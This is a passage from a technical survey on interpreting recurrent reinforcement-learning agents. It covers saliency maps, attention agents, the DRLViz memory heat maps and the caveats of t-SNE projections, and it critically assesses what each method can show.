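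One test catches many of these errors. The researcher runs the network for a single step on a stored image and the stored state from before the update, then checks that the resulting state and action probabilities match the stored ones within a small tolerance. Repeating the whole episode is a poorer test because recurrent layers can give slightly different results from run to run on some versions of the graphics-card software, according to PyTorch's documentation. When two actions are about equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the agent takes, and it then sees different images. The single-step test doesn't detect a missing reset or misplaced simulator data. To find those, the researcher has to check the first row of each episode and view a few images next to their labels.

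### Whose path to record

Letting the agent choose its own path shows the memory states that occur in real use, but a well-trained agent makes few of the mistakes a researcher would most like to see. One of the DRLViz researchers remarked that as training improves an agent, it meets fewer dead ends and may forget how to escape them. If an agent enters a dead end in one episode out of 50, a sample of 20 episodes has only a 33 per cent chance of including at least one such episode.

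The alternative is to fix the path in advance, usually by having a person steer. The script feeds the images from that path to the network, lets the hidden state update as usual, and ignores the actions the agent would have taken. The person can walk into dead ends on purpose or pass the blue sphere early. Two agents can also receive the same images, so any difference between their hidden states comes from the agents rather than the route. Dwivedi and colleagues used human paths to study PointNav and ObjectNav agents.

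The drawback of having a person steer is that the agent's memory may enter states it would never reach when the agent steers. Suppose the agent's network gives "left" a probability of 0.99 and the person turns right. The next image then follows from an action the agent would rarely take, and the resulting hidden state may be unlike any in training. Some agents, including those of Mirowski and colleagues, also take their previous action as an input. The script has to give these agents the person's action, because the agent's own choice would not match the images.

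The researcher can roughly measure how serious this is by counting how often the agent's most probable action matches the person's, and by checking whether each hidden state lies close to some state from the agent's own runs. If both checks show close agreement, the fixed path is probably a fair substitute.

As a compromise, a person can steer the agent into a dead end and then hand over control. The agent chooses its own actions from then on, but its recurrent state at the handover comes from a path the person chose. The effects of that path may last, since Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations can disturb the policy long afterwards. It seems best to use the agent's own runs for any claim about what it normally does, and fixed paths for rare events and comparisons.

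### General-purpose toolkits

Two toolkits were made specifically for reinforcement-learning agents, but neither is a good choice for reading a recurrent state. *ChainerRL Visualizer* (Ishikawa, 2019) presents a browser tool for agents built with the ChainerRL library. The user can run an episode, step forwards and backwards through it, and see the action probabilities, value estimate and saliency maps. The tool has a `contains_rnn` setting for agents with a recurrent layer, but it doesn't display their hidden state. According to Chainer's project page, it also can't make saliency maps for models that include a recurrent network. The developers promised a fix, but the project has been archived and read-only since 6 February 2023.

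*rld* calculates how much each part of the observation contributed to the action at each step. It uses Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, and can load agents trained with RLlib. It expects a model that returns action scores for a given observation, with no mention of a recurrent state. It accepts observations made of several named parts, so with extra code a researcher could perhaps pass the recorded hidden state as one of those parts and get attributions for the memory too. The developers describe the project as early-stage with very limited functionality, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it.

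Libraries that work with any PyTorch model are more useful here and are still being developed. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents nnsight, which lets a researcher read or change any layer's output, and take gradients, without writing hooks. Most of its examples involve language models, but it can wrap any PyTorch module. For a navigation agent, the script would open one trace per step and pass the hidden state from each step to the next. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight came out in 2026.

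Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) developed TorchLens, which saves the result of every operation in a model, including those that hooks miss because they don't belong to a module. It has been tested on more than 700 models, some of them recurrent. A lighter recording mode saves selected activations over many rollouts and can write them straight to disk. To check its recordings, TorchLens can run the rest of the network from each saved activation to test whether the output stays the same, then substitute random values to test whether the output changes. It doesn't work with models that PyTorch has compiled for speed. Version 2.17.0 dates from 1 May 2026, according to pepy.tech.

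Neither library is likely to expose the gates of a fused GRU, because they are computed inside one compiled call that the library's Python code can't access. The researcher still has to write the GRU out step by step. The hooks above are then enough to record an agent as small as the DRLViz one, and the libraries are mainly useful for larger networks or for experiments that change activations as well as record them.

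## Explaining the response to the current image with saliency maps

If a researcher logs the camera image and the hidden state before the update at each step, they can rerun any single step of an episode. They can then make a saliency map, an overlay that shows which pixels most affect the agent's output at that step.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency uses the derivative of an action score with respect to each pixel of the current image. For an old image, the chain of derivatives has a long middle part that runs from one hidden state to the next. For the current image, that part disappears:

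$$\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial f_t} \cdot \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The researcher picks one action and computes its whole row with one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. The researcher then adds up the absolute values of each pixel's three colour entries and displays the totals as brightness.

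The maps are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues found them generally poor for Atari agents. They point out that the derivative gives the change to the image that would raise the output fastest, which need not look like anything in a real frame.

Grad-CAM, a coarser method, takes derivatives with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each feature map $A_k$, it averages the derivative of the action's probability over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

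$$\text{map} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\right)$$

The DRLViz agent's last convolutional layer has a 10 by 4 grid, so each cell of the map would cover about 11 by 16 pixels.

In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a simulated drone that collects cubes. Its policy is a convolutional network without memory. In one example saliency map from a well-trained policy, the nearest cube was brightest, followed by the next one. In the map for a faulty policy that never turned left, the horizon was brightest, and the policy didn't react to a cube on the left. Luo and colleagues warn that methods like Grad-CAM were made for single images, not for the series of images an agent receives.

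### Blurring one patch at a time

Perturbation saliency changes part of the image and measures what happens to the output. Greydanus and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Run the network on the recorded image $x_t$ and hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and note the action scores $u_t$.
2. Blur a small patch of the image, centred on pixel $(i, j)$.
3. Run the network on the blurred image, again starting from $h_{t-1}$, and note the new scores $u'_t$.
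4. Give the patch half the squared change in the scores, then restore the image and move to the next patch.

The blurred image is a mixture of the original and a fully blurred copy $B(x_t)$:

$$x'_t = (1 - M_{ij}) \odot x_t + M_{ij} \odot B(x_t)$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 over a few pixels, so the patch has no hard edge. The score is:

$$S(i,j) = \frac{1}{2} \lVert u_t - u'_t \rVert^2$$

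Suppose that blurring a health pack lowers the score for "forward" from 2.0 to 1.2, raises the score for "left" from 1.0 to 1.6, and doesn't change the other three. The saliency of that patch is ½ × (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.5. If blurring a piece of wall changes one score by 0.1, the saliency of that patch is 0.005. Squaring makes the health pack look a hundred times as important as the wall, although blurring it changes the scores only ten times as much.

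Greydanus and colleagues compare the scores before the softmax because this gave sharper maps, but this comparison can mislead. If blurring a patch raised all five scores by 1, the patch would get a saliency of 2.5 even though the action probabilities would not change. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 method that instead gives a high saliency only if the alteration lowers the chosen action's Q-value substantially more than the other actions' Q-values.

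The blur is meant to remove information without adding any. A grey square would also hide the health pack, but it would add four edges and a colour that the network might respond to. However, blurring the middle of a plain wall leaves the image unchanged, so the patch scores zero even if the agent is turning because of the wall.

Greydanus and colleagues save time by testing only every fifth pixel in each direction. On the DRLViz agent's images, this would still require 299 patches per step, or about 157,000 reruns for a full episode. Greydanus and colleagues also make a second map from the change in the value estimate, and this map often highlights different objects from the action map.

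### What happens to the memory

This procedure changes only the current frame and starts every rerun from the recorded $h_{t-1}$, so the map shows which parts of the image matter given that memory. The same image can produce a different map when the memory is different, which may be why the DRLViz overlay marked the blue sphere at one encounter and not at the other.

The script has to reload $h_{t-1}$ before each rerun. Otherwise, the memory advances by 299 steps of almost the same image, and the last patches are tested with a different memory than the first ones.

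An object can be missing from the map because the agent doesn't use it, or because the memory already contains what the agent needs to know about it. In the one-unit example above, the health pack has left the view, so no map of the current image can mark it.

The map also leaves out anything the agent stores for later. If a red armour comes into view while the agent is heading for the green one, blurring the red one may not change the current action but may change a turn forty steps later. To look for such effects, a researcher could score the change in the hidden state $h_t$ instead of $u_t$, though some changes in $h_t$ never affect an action.

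### Altering an object in every earlier image

To include the effect of memory, a researcher can alter an object in every frame since the agent first saw it and replay the history. Suppose a health pack came into view at step 100 and the agent turned left at step 300. The researcher loads the recorded $h_{99}$, removes the health pack from images 100 to 300, and runs the network through them in order, updating the hidden state each time. Half the squared change in the scores at step 300 then measures the effect of having seen the health pack. If the health pack is out of view at step 300, the effect must come through the memory.

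This takes 201 network steps, compared with one for a single patch, but the same replay gives a score for every step from 100 to 300, so computing time is a minor concern. Editing the images is more work. The health pack moves across the picture as the camera turns, so either the script needs the pack's outline in every frame or the simulator has to render the recorded path again without the pack. Finding out which sighting mattered requires a separate replay for each one.

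The more serious problem with changing any old image is that the agent might have moved differently in response and never seen the later images. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) raises a similar objection to methods that search for a better sequence of actions close to the recorded one. Once the new path diverges from the recorded path, the agent may reach situations where repeating the recorded action makes no sense.

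The researcher can at least find the step after which the replay becomes much weaker evidence, by comparing the most probable action at each step of the replay with the recorded one. Until the two first differ, an agent that always takes the most probable action would have followed the recorded path even without the object, provided that removing the object has no physical effect.

The agent can also run freely in a simulator without the health pack, with every random event repeated. *ACTER* (2024), which finds small changes to past actions that would have prevented a failure, relies on this kind of control over the environment or on a model that approximates it. But by step 300 the agent may be in another part of the room, so its action could differ because of either its position or its memory.

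| What changes | What stays as recorded | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of the current image | Memory and path | Effect of the patch, given this memory |
| An object in every image since it appeared | Path | Effect of having seen the object, on this path |
| The object's presence in the simulator | Random events | Total effect of the object, including a different path |

### What the maps showed in Atari games

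Greydanus and colleagues' agents had four convolutional layers and an LSTM with 256 units. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable. Before seeing the maps, they had thought from watching it play that it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

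The agent may ignore the ball, but the ball's absence from the saliency map isn't good evidence that it does. The LSTM processed the ball in earlier frames and could have stored its position and direction, in which case blurring it in one frame would change little. Altering the ball in every frame would distinguish the two explanations.

The best test of the method used agents whose reasons for acting the researchers already knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to show which move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents got random hints. The two kinds of agent played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the saliency maps clearly separated them in all three games. Among 31 students who watched a Breakout agent of each kind, 35.5 per cent judged the control agent more robust from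 video alone, and 58.1 per cent did so after seeing the maps. The test shows that the method can find a strong cue in the current image, but it did not involve a cue that the agent had to remember.

Their memory test, which shrinks the LSTM's cell by 1 per cent, uses the same kind of score. With $m$ for the cell, it is:

$$S_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{2} \lVert u(m) - u(0.99\,m) \rVert^2$$

Shrinking the cell weakens the memory slightly relative to the features of the current image. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear than in Pong and Breakout, and Greydanus and colleagues thought that understanding memory might need very different tools. They also worried that the policy is simply more sensitive just before the ball arrives. A researcher could check this by shrinking the image features by 1 per cent at the same steps. If the scores for memory and image features peak together,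 the peak is not specific to memory.

Another limitation is that shrinking the cell scales all 256 values by the same factor, which is only one of many ways to change it. A unit that records a health pack as 0.74 would drop to 0.73, and the agent would probably still act as if it had seen one.

### Attribution to a hidden layer

A pixel saliency map shows where the network is sensitive but not what it detected there, so researchers have also traced an agent's output back to a hidden layer. One detailed example uses an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent is a convolutional network that receives one 64 by 64 image and outputs action probabilities and a value estimate, which here is roughly the chance of reaching the coin.

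The researchers used integrated gradients. If $A$ is the activations of a convolutional layer and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the method scales the activations up from zero and averages the derivative along the way:

$$\text{attribution} = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

The entries add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate and what it would be if the layer's activations were all zero. The researchers grouped the layer's channels into a few features, several of which detected coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

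They tested the result by editing the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaw failures reached 32.20 per cent, so the edited agent must have had another way to detect them.

They chose an agent without memory to avoid displaying several frames at once, and the game draws the character's speed in a corner of the image. Parts of the analysis depend on this choice. The attribution accounts for the whole value estimate, apart from the constant $F(0)$, only because the estimate depends only on the image. In an agent with a GRU, $F$ would also take $h_{t-1}$ as an input, so the memory's contribution would be hidden in $F(0)$, which would vary from step to step.

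The explanations of errors also depend on the agent having no memory. At one point, its value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. The cause had to be in the current image, and it was a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network mistook for a coin. In a recurrent agent, the cause could be in an earlier image. The search for features would still work, because the convolutional layers come before the GRU and don't depend on the memory. The weight edit would still work as well, but it would also change what the agent remembers.

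### Testing claims made from saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that 11 papers in a set of 90 used saliency maps to support claims about an agent, with 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state of the game rather than just the pixels. In Breakout, maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should move with the gap when the whole wall of bricks shifts sideways, but it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right.

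In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or setting it to random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, while the score's saliency over time stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was at most 0.274. They also tested the claim that nearby enemies are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to their saliency, with correlations between -0.063 and 0.039.

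These results undermine the explanations drawn from the maps more than the maps themselves. In Breakout, the network may have been sensitive to the gap in that position, but concluding that it recognises gaps in general was a mistake. In Amidar, the agent did depend on the score looking normal, but the strength of the highlight didn't show how much.

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps, but as a source of falsifiable hypotheses. Each hypothesis should name the salient object, the representation the agent is thought to have learned, and the behaviour it leads to. For a navigation agent, the hypothesis might be that a doorway is salient because the agent recognises doorways and heads for them. The researcher would test this by moving the doorway in the simulator and checking whether the highlight moves with it and the agent heads for its new position.

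Their own agents had no recurrent layer, and they caution that repeated changes would not work well on agents with one, because these agents can remember earlier changes. Restoring the recorded hidden state before each change removes the memory of earlier ones. However, the restored state may still include the doorway's old position, so an agent that still heads there could be relying on memory.

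Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make saliency maps more reliable by measuring them instead of judging them by eye. They summed the saliency on each object, averaged it over a fixed set of 50 images, and repeated this throughout training. Saliency methods tend to highlight edges whatever the agent has learned, but because the images stay the same, any change in the result must come from the agent's weights.

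In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms all first shifted their saliency from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play noticeably improved. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to placing about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, while the A2C and PPO agents stayed near 20 per cent. When Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall affected none of the agents.

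This answers part of Atrey and colleagues' criticism, because the saliency pattern correctly separated the agents that failed from those that didn't. Beylier and colleagues agree that the measurements alone can't show whether an agent uses a feature, so they add behavioural tests. A fixed set of images would not be enough for a recurrent agent, because each image needs a hidden state, and a state recorded at one stage of training may have a different meaning under the weights from another stage. The researcher would have to store whole image sequences and replay them at every stage, which brings back the problem that the agent didn't choose the path.

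### Agents built to show where they look

All of these methods examine an agent after training. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, instead built an Atari agent that has to select parts of the image in order to act. Its lower layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each with a key (a short description used for matching) and a value (the information to pass on). An LSTM higher up produces four queries from its state at the previous step. For each query $q$, the agent compares the query with the key $K_{ij}$ at every position, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values $V_{ij}$:

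$$w_{ij} = \text{softmax}(q \cdot K_{ij})$$

$$\text{answer} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The only information the LSTM receives from the image is the four answers. The weights therefore form an attention map that is part of the agent's own calculation and can be obtained without blurring. Because the queries come from the LSTM, the map also shows how memory directs the agent to particular parts of the image. When Mott and colleagues replaced the queries with fixed ones, the median score over seven games fell from 541 to 275 per cent of the human level, although the agent did better in one game, Seaquest.

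An attention map shows where the LSTM's information came from, but not whether that information changed the action. The weights add up to 1 at every step, so some positions are always bright, even if the action depends only on the LSTM's memory. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not fully explain the agent's behavior, and they ran two tests. In one, they set all weights below a tenth of the maximum to zero, and the scores in four games didn't get worse. The agent evidently doesn't need the dark areas, but the test doesn't show which bright areas it uses. In the other, they pasted an extra fish into Seaquest frames where a fish wouldn't normally appear. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired at it. Because the fish existed only in the image, firing didn't remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is better evidence that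 the fish caused the action, though it is a single demonstration.

The attention map also doesn't distinguish what the agent sees now from what it remembers. The agent's lower layers include a second recurrent network, a convolutional LSTM, which keeps a memory at each grid position, so a bright position may be important because of what is there now or what was there several frames ago. When Mott and colleagues blurred single frames to check the map, the resulting saliency matched it well, but their published example comes from Ms. Pacman, where the whole maze is always in view. A navigation agent's camera turns, so an old memory at a grid position may belong to a different part of the room.

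### An attention branch for a robot

*Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) added attention maps to a navigation policy that was already trained. The policy is a deep Q-network without a recurrent layer. It receives a camera image in which colours mark furniture, walls and floor, and the angle and distance to the next waypoint. It then chooses between forward, left and right. It reached the goal in 45 of 50 trials in simulation and 8 of 10 with a real robot.

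The researchers froze the Q-network's weights and attached a small second network, the attention branch, to its convolutional layers. They trained the branch to choose the same action as the Q-network and averaged the feature maps of its last convolutional layer to make the attention map. On average, the maps highlighted the left side of the image for left turns and the right side for right turns. When the researchers gave the network the same image with a different waypoint angle, the highlight moved to the furniture on the side of the new waypoint.

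Freezing the Q-network's weights keeps the robot's performance unchanged, but it also means that the Q-network doesn't depend on the attention map. The map shows what the branch uses to predict the Q-network's action, and the branch could reach the same action for different reasons than the Q-network. Maruyama and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highlighted areas from the image and measuring how often the branch still predicted the Q-network's action. Its accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random areas. Rerunning the Q-network on the same altered images would be a more direct test.

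In a convolutional-recurrent agent, such a branch would receive the convolutional features but not the hidden state, so it would have to predict from the image alone an action that depends partly on memory. Where the same image leads to different actions, the branch could learn only which action is more common, and its map would highlight the parts of the image associated with that action. Maruyama and colleagues feed the waypoint into the convolutional layers as extra feature maps, and a researcher could give the branch the hidden state in the same way. The branch could then predict the action better, but the map would still mark only places in the current image.

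## Displaying the recurrent memory over an episode

A saliency map covers one image at one step and omits what the hidden state already contained. Researchers who have recorded the hidden states can also plot them directly. Jaunet and colleagues did this for the item-collecting agent with DRLViz, a browser tool that displays the memory alongside what the agent saw and did.

### The heat map

The basic display is a heat map in which each column is the hidden state $h_t$ at one step, in order of time, and each row is one of its 128 units. DRLViz colours negative values blue, positive values orange and values near zero grey. A GRU unit's value always stays between -1 and 1, so the same colour scale works for every unit and every episode.

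A unit that holds its value for a long time appears as a horizontal stripe, and a unit that reacts to each new image appears as a row that changes colour frequently. If many rows change colour at the same step, much of the memory changed at once.

DRLViz aligns the heat map with other recorded data to show what happened at each step. Above and below the heat map, it shows the camera image, the action probabilities, a map of the agent's path, and timelines of simulator data such as which items were in view. Moving one slider updates all of them to the same step.

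A strong colour doesn't mean that the unit affected the action. Jaunet and colleagues argue that modern training methods make high activations very unlikely in unused features. But a unit that stays at 0.9 throughout the episode adds the same amounts to the five action scores at every step, so it can't explain why the agent turned at one step and not at another. Jaunet and colleagues also considered displaying derivatives of the action probabilities, but found it hard to do so without making the tool too complicated.

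### Reordering the rows

The numbering of units is arbitrary, so related rows may be far apart. DRLViz can sort the rows by their values over the whole episode or a selected interval. Two of its criteria are:

$$\text{activation}_i = \sum_t |h_{t,i}|$$

$$\text{change}_i = \sum_t |h_{t+1,i} - h_{t,i}|$$

A third criterion, "stable", puts the rows with the least change first. A fourth compares a unit's average over the selected interval with its average over the episode and looks for large differences, although its name in the tool is "similar". Four made-up units over four steps show how much the choice matters. The last column uses steps 1 and 2 as the selected interval:

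| Unit | Values | Activation | Change | Interval against episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | -0.8, -0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Unit B is the most interesting because it switches once and then holds its value, as a record of an event would. Over the whole episode, sorting by activation or stability puts the constant unit A first, and sorting by change puts the flickering unit C first. Only the fourth criterion puts B first, and it does so because the interval ends where B switches. The researcher can also find B by selecting the interval, sorting by stability within it, and looking for rows that change colour at its edge.

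DRLViz can also use one-dimensional t-SNE, a projection method, to place units with similar histories next to each other. It uses absolute values for this, so -0.8 and 0.8 count as the same.

### Projecting hidden states with t-SNE

DRLViz also uses t-SNE to compare whole hidden states. Each step becomes a dot in a two-dimensional plot, and steps with similar hidden states should appear close together. The user can draw a loop around a group of dots to select those steps in the heat map.

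The method first turns distances between hidden states into neighbour probabilities. For the states at steps $i$ and $j$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The method chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each step, so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The researcher sets this number, called the perplexity. Averaging $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and dividing by the number of steps gives a single value $p_{ij}$ for each pair. The dots $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the plot get a similar value:

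$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The method then moves the dots to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of values:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Because each term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, the loss increases much more when two near neighbours are separated than when the distance between two dissimilar states is wrong. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (2024) describes t-SNE as ignoring far-away points and warns that distortions in such plots are hard to detect by eye. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), the sizes and relative positions of clusters also need not match the original data.

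The plot can also make weak clusters look strong. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the constant cancels in the fraction for $p_{j|i}$. Suppose states in the same cluster are 1 apart and states in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.0 and 10.4. States in different clusters are now barely farther apart than states in the same cluster, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. The plot can still correctly show which states are nearest to each other, but not how much nearer they are.

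Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't place one point far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters, so an unusual memory state, such as one from a rare dead end, might look normal in the plot. *All the single cells* (2024), a review for biologists, points out that the layout also varies from run to run. Repeating the projection several times is therefore worthwhile.

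Consecutive hidden states are often similar because the GRU keeps much of each old value. The plot will therefore tend to group consecutive steps whatever the agent is doing, so a cluster made of one continuous interval is weak evidence of a distinct memory state. A cluster is better evidence if it contains steps from many episodes, all with the agent in the same situation.

### From the whole episode to a few units

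A DRLViz user starts with the whole episode, narrows it to an interval, and then selects the rows that seem related to what the agent did. The tool keeps the row order when the user opens another episode, so the user can easily check the same units again.

The timelines help the user choose the interval by showing the agent's health, when it collected an item, whether an item was in view and in which direction, and how much the agent's orientation varied over three consecutive steps. The user can also drag a timeline over the heat map to look for rows that change with it. In one comparison, more units were active when the agent faced health packs than when it faced a dead end. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the extra units may encode information about health packs, but these units could equally relate to moving towards something.

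The last timeline, decision ambiguity, is meant to show how unsure the agent is. Jaunet and colleagues define it as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities and give its range as 0 ("sure") to 1 ("unsure"). With five actions, it can't get anywhere near 0. The probabilities always average 0.2, so when one action has a probability of 1 and the others 0, the population variance is:

$$V = \frac{(1 - 0.2)^2 + 4 \times (0 - 0.2)^2}{5} = 0.16$$

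The variance can be at most 0.16, so the score never falls below 0.84. Unless the software rescales the score before plotting it, even a completely certain agent appears unsure. Dividing the variance by 0.16 before computing the score would make it range from 0 to 1.

A common alternative is entropy, $-\sum_a p_a \log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$. Dividing it by $\log 5$ gives a range from 0 to 1.

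| Action probabilities | 1 - V | 1 - V/0.16 | Entropy / log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and four of 0.025 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 and four of 0.075 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two measures rank the third and fourth rows differently. Entropy is lower in the fourth row because the agent has ruled out three actions, while variance gives more weight to the clear favourite in the third. Neither measure accounts for what the actions do. An agent split between "forward" and "forward and right" is hardly hesitating, but it gets the same score as one split between "left" and "right".

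### The study with three researchers

Each of the three researchers who tested DRLViz watched a 10-minute demonstration on a simpler task, then spent 35 minutes exploring recordings of the item-collecting agent while thinking aloud. A questionnaire and a discussion followed.

All three researchers rated the t-SNE plot the most useful view, and each used it as a starting point for at least one episode. They found the zoom on the memory hard to use because they lost sight of the rows they were following. One felt overwhelmed at first. He also said he didn't fully understand how the projection-based row order helped, and suggested sorting rows by how they respond when a particular item comes into view.

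The researchers concluded that the agent deals with one item at a time and stores which items it has collected, but not the positions of every item it has seen. The two units that seemed to record the collection of the health pack fit this account. Another unit, which fits it less well, became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected it. The researcher who found this unit interpreted it as recording whether the agent had seen the health pack, but a unit recording that should stay active after the pickup. Its activity would better fit a record that the agent has seen the health pack but not yet collected it, which would mean that the agent also stores something about uncollected items.

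The study's main weakness is that nobody knew in advance what the agent's units encoded, so it couldn't measure how often the three researchers were right. Accounts of who they were also conflict. According to the DRLViz paper, they came from two laboratories, and one of them had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz. Jaunet writes in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that all three came from his own laboratory and took no part in designing the tool. He also reports that early reviewers considered the study a weak point. Jaunet and colleagues describe the findings as hints for hypotheses that need testing outside DRLViz.

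### Revising the interpretation of one unit

An interpretation based on a single episode can easily be wrong. For example, the third researcher selected a cluster in the t-SNE plot and found that it was one continuous interval, from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He sorted the rows by stability within that interval and noticed a unit that was blue throughout it and orange for the rest of the episode. He concluded that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour.

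Other episodes didn't fit this pattern. In one, the unit started out grey, although the agent hadn't seen the green armour there either. Replays showed that the first episode had started with the red armour in view, and this second one with no armour in view. In a third episode, the green armour was in view from the start and the unit was orange throughout.

| Situation | Unit's colour | Sign |
|---|---|---|
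| No armour in view at the start | Grey | Near zero |
| Red armour in view, green not yet seen | Blue | Negative |
| Green armour seen | Orange | Positive |
| Green armour collected, red in view | Orange | Positive |

He now concluded that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen an armour of either colour and whether it had collected the green one. A display of absolute values would have hidden the switch from blue to orange, which was most of the evidence.

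The revised interpretation may also be wrong. The unit's activation could, for example, reflect the search for the first item, since that search largely ends when the green armour comes into view. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could place a green armour in view after the agent has collected one, or show the agent the red armour at different times before the green one.

Checking other episodes also helps rule out coincidences. If each of the 128 units switches once at a random step in a 525-step episode, a given unit has an 11 in 525 chance, or about 2 per cent, of switching within five steps of a particular event. On average, 2.7 of the 128 units would match that event by luck in one episode, but only about 0.06 would match it in both of two episodes. However, extra episodes don't help distinguish between explanations that always go together, such as armours collected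 and time elapsed.

### Halving the memory, and limits of scale

The researchers noticed that some units seemed redundant or hardly active. Jaunet and colleagues followed this up with a small ablation test on a different agent, which had 512 units and an easier task, collecting health packs to survive. They kept the 256 units with the highest activation, replaced the rest with zeros, and ran 100 episodes under each condition.

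| Average per episode | Full memory | Half memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 503.98 | 493.92 |
| Health packs collected | 37.56 | 37.88 |
| Poison collected | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| Health | 81.47 | 81.61 |

The agent survived 2 per cent fewer steps with half its memory. Jaunet and colleagues take this as a sign that at least 256 of its units may be unnecessary. They don't report how much the results varied between episodes, so the small differences could be noise. They also don't report what happens when the agent keeps a random half, or the least active half, so the test doesn't show that activation is a good way to choose units. The test also doesn't show that the four-item agent could do without half of its 128 units.

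In a later online demonstration, Jaunet and his collaborators compared several ways of choosing which units to keep. The best kept the quarter of units that changed most, plus some that they picked by hand. They added these units because the units' activation seemed related to the last item, which the agent had trouble reaching with other reductions.

DRLViz runs out of screen space beyond about 1,200 steps or 1,000 units, because each cell becomes smaller than a pixel. The two-layer GRU in SEMNAV has 4,096 units, so its heat map would have to group rows or show only some of them. Jaunet and colleagues planned to combine rows and steps into more compact displays, and to line up episodes at an event such as collecting an item. The simulator timelines are specific to ViZDoom, so adapting them to a new environment takes some programming.

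### Searching many runs with DynamicsExplorer

DRLViz users have to find patterns and check them in other episodes by eye. Wenbin He and colleagues built DynamicsExplorer to search many runs at once. Their ball-in-maze agent has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an LSTM with 256 units, and it can tilt the maze in one of four ways or do nothing. They tested the agent in simulation from 12 starting positions at each of 10 friction values, for a total of 120 runs of up to 400 frames each.

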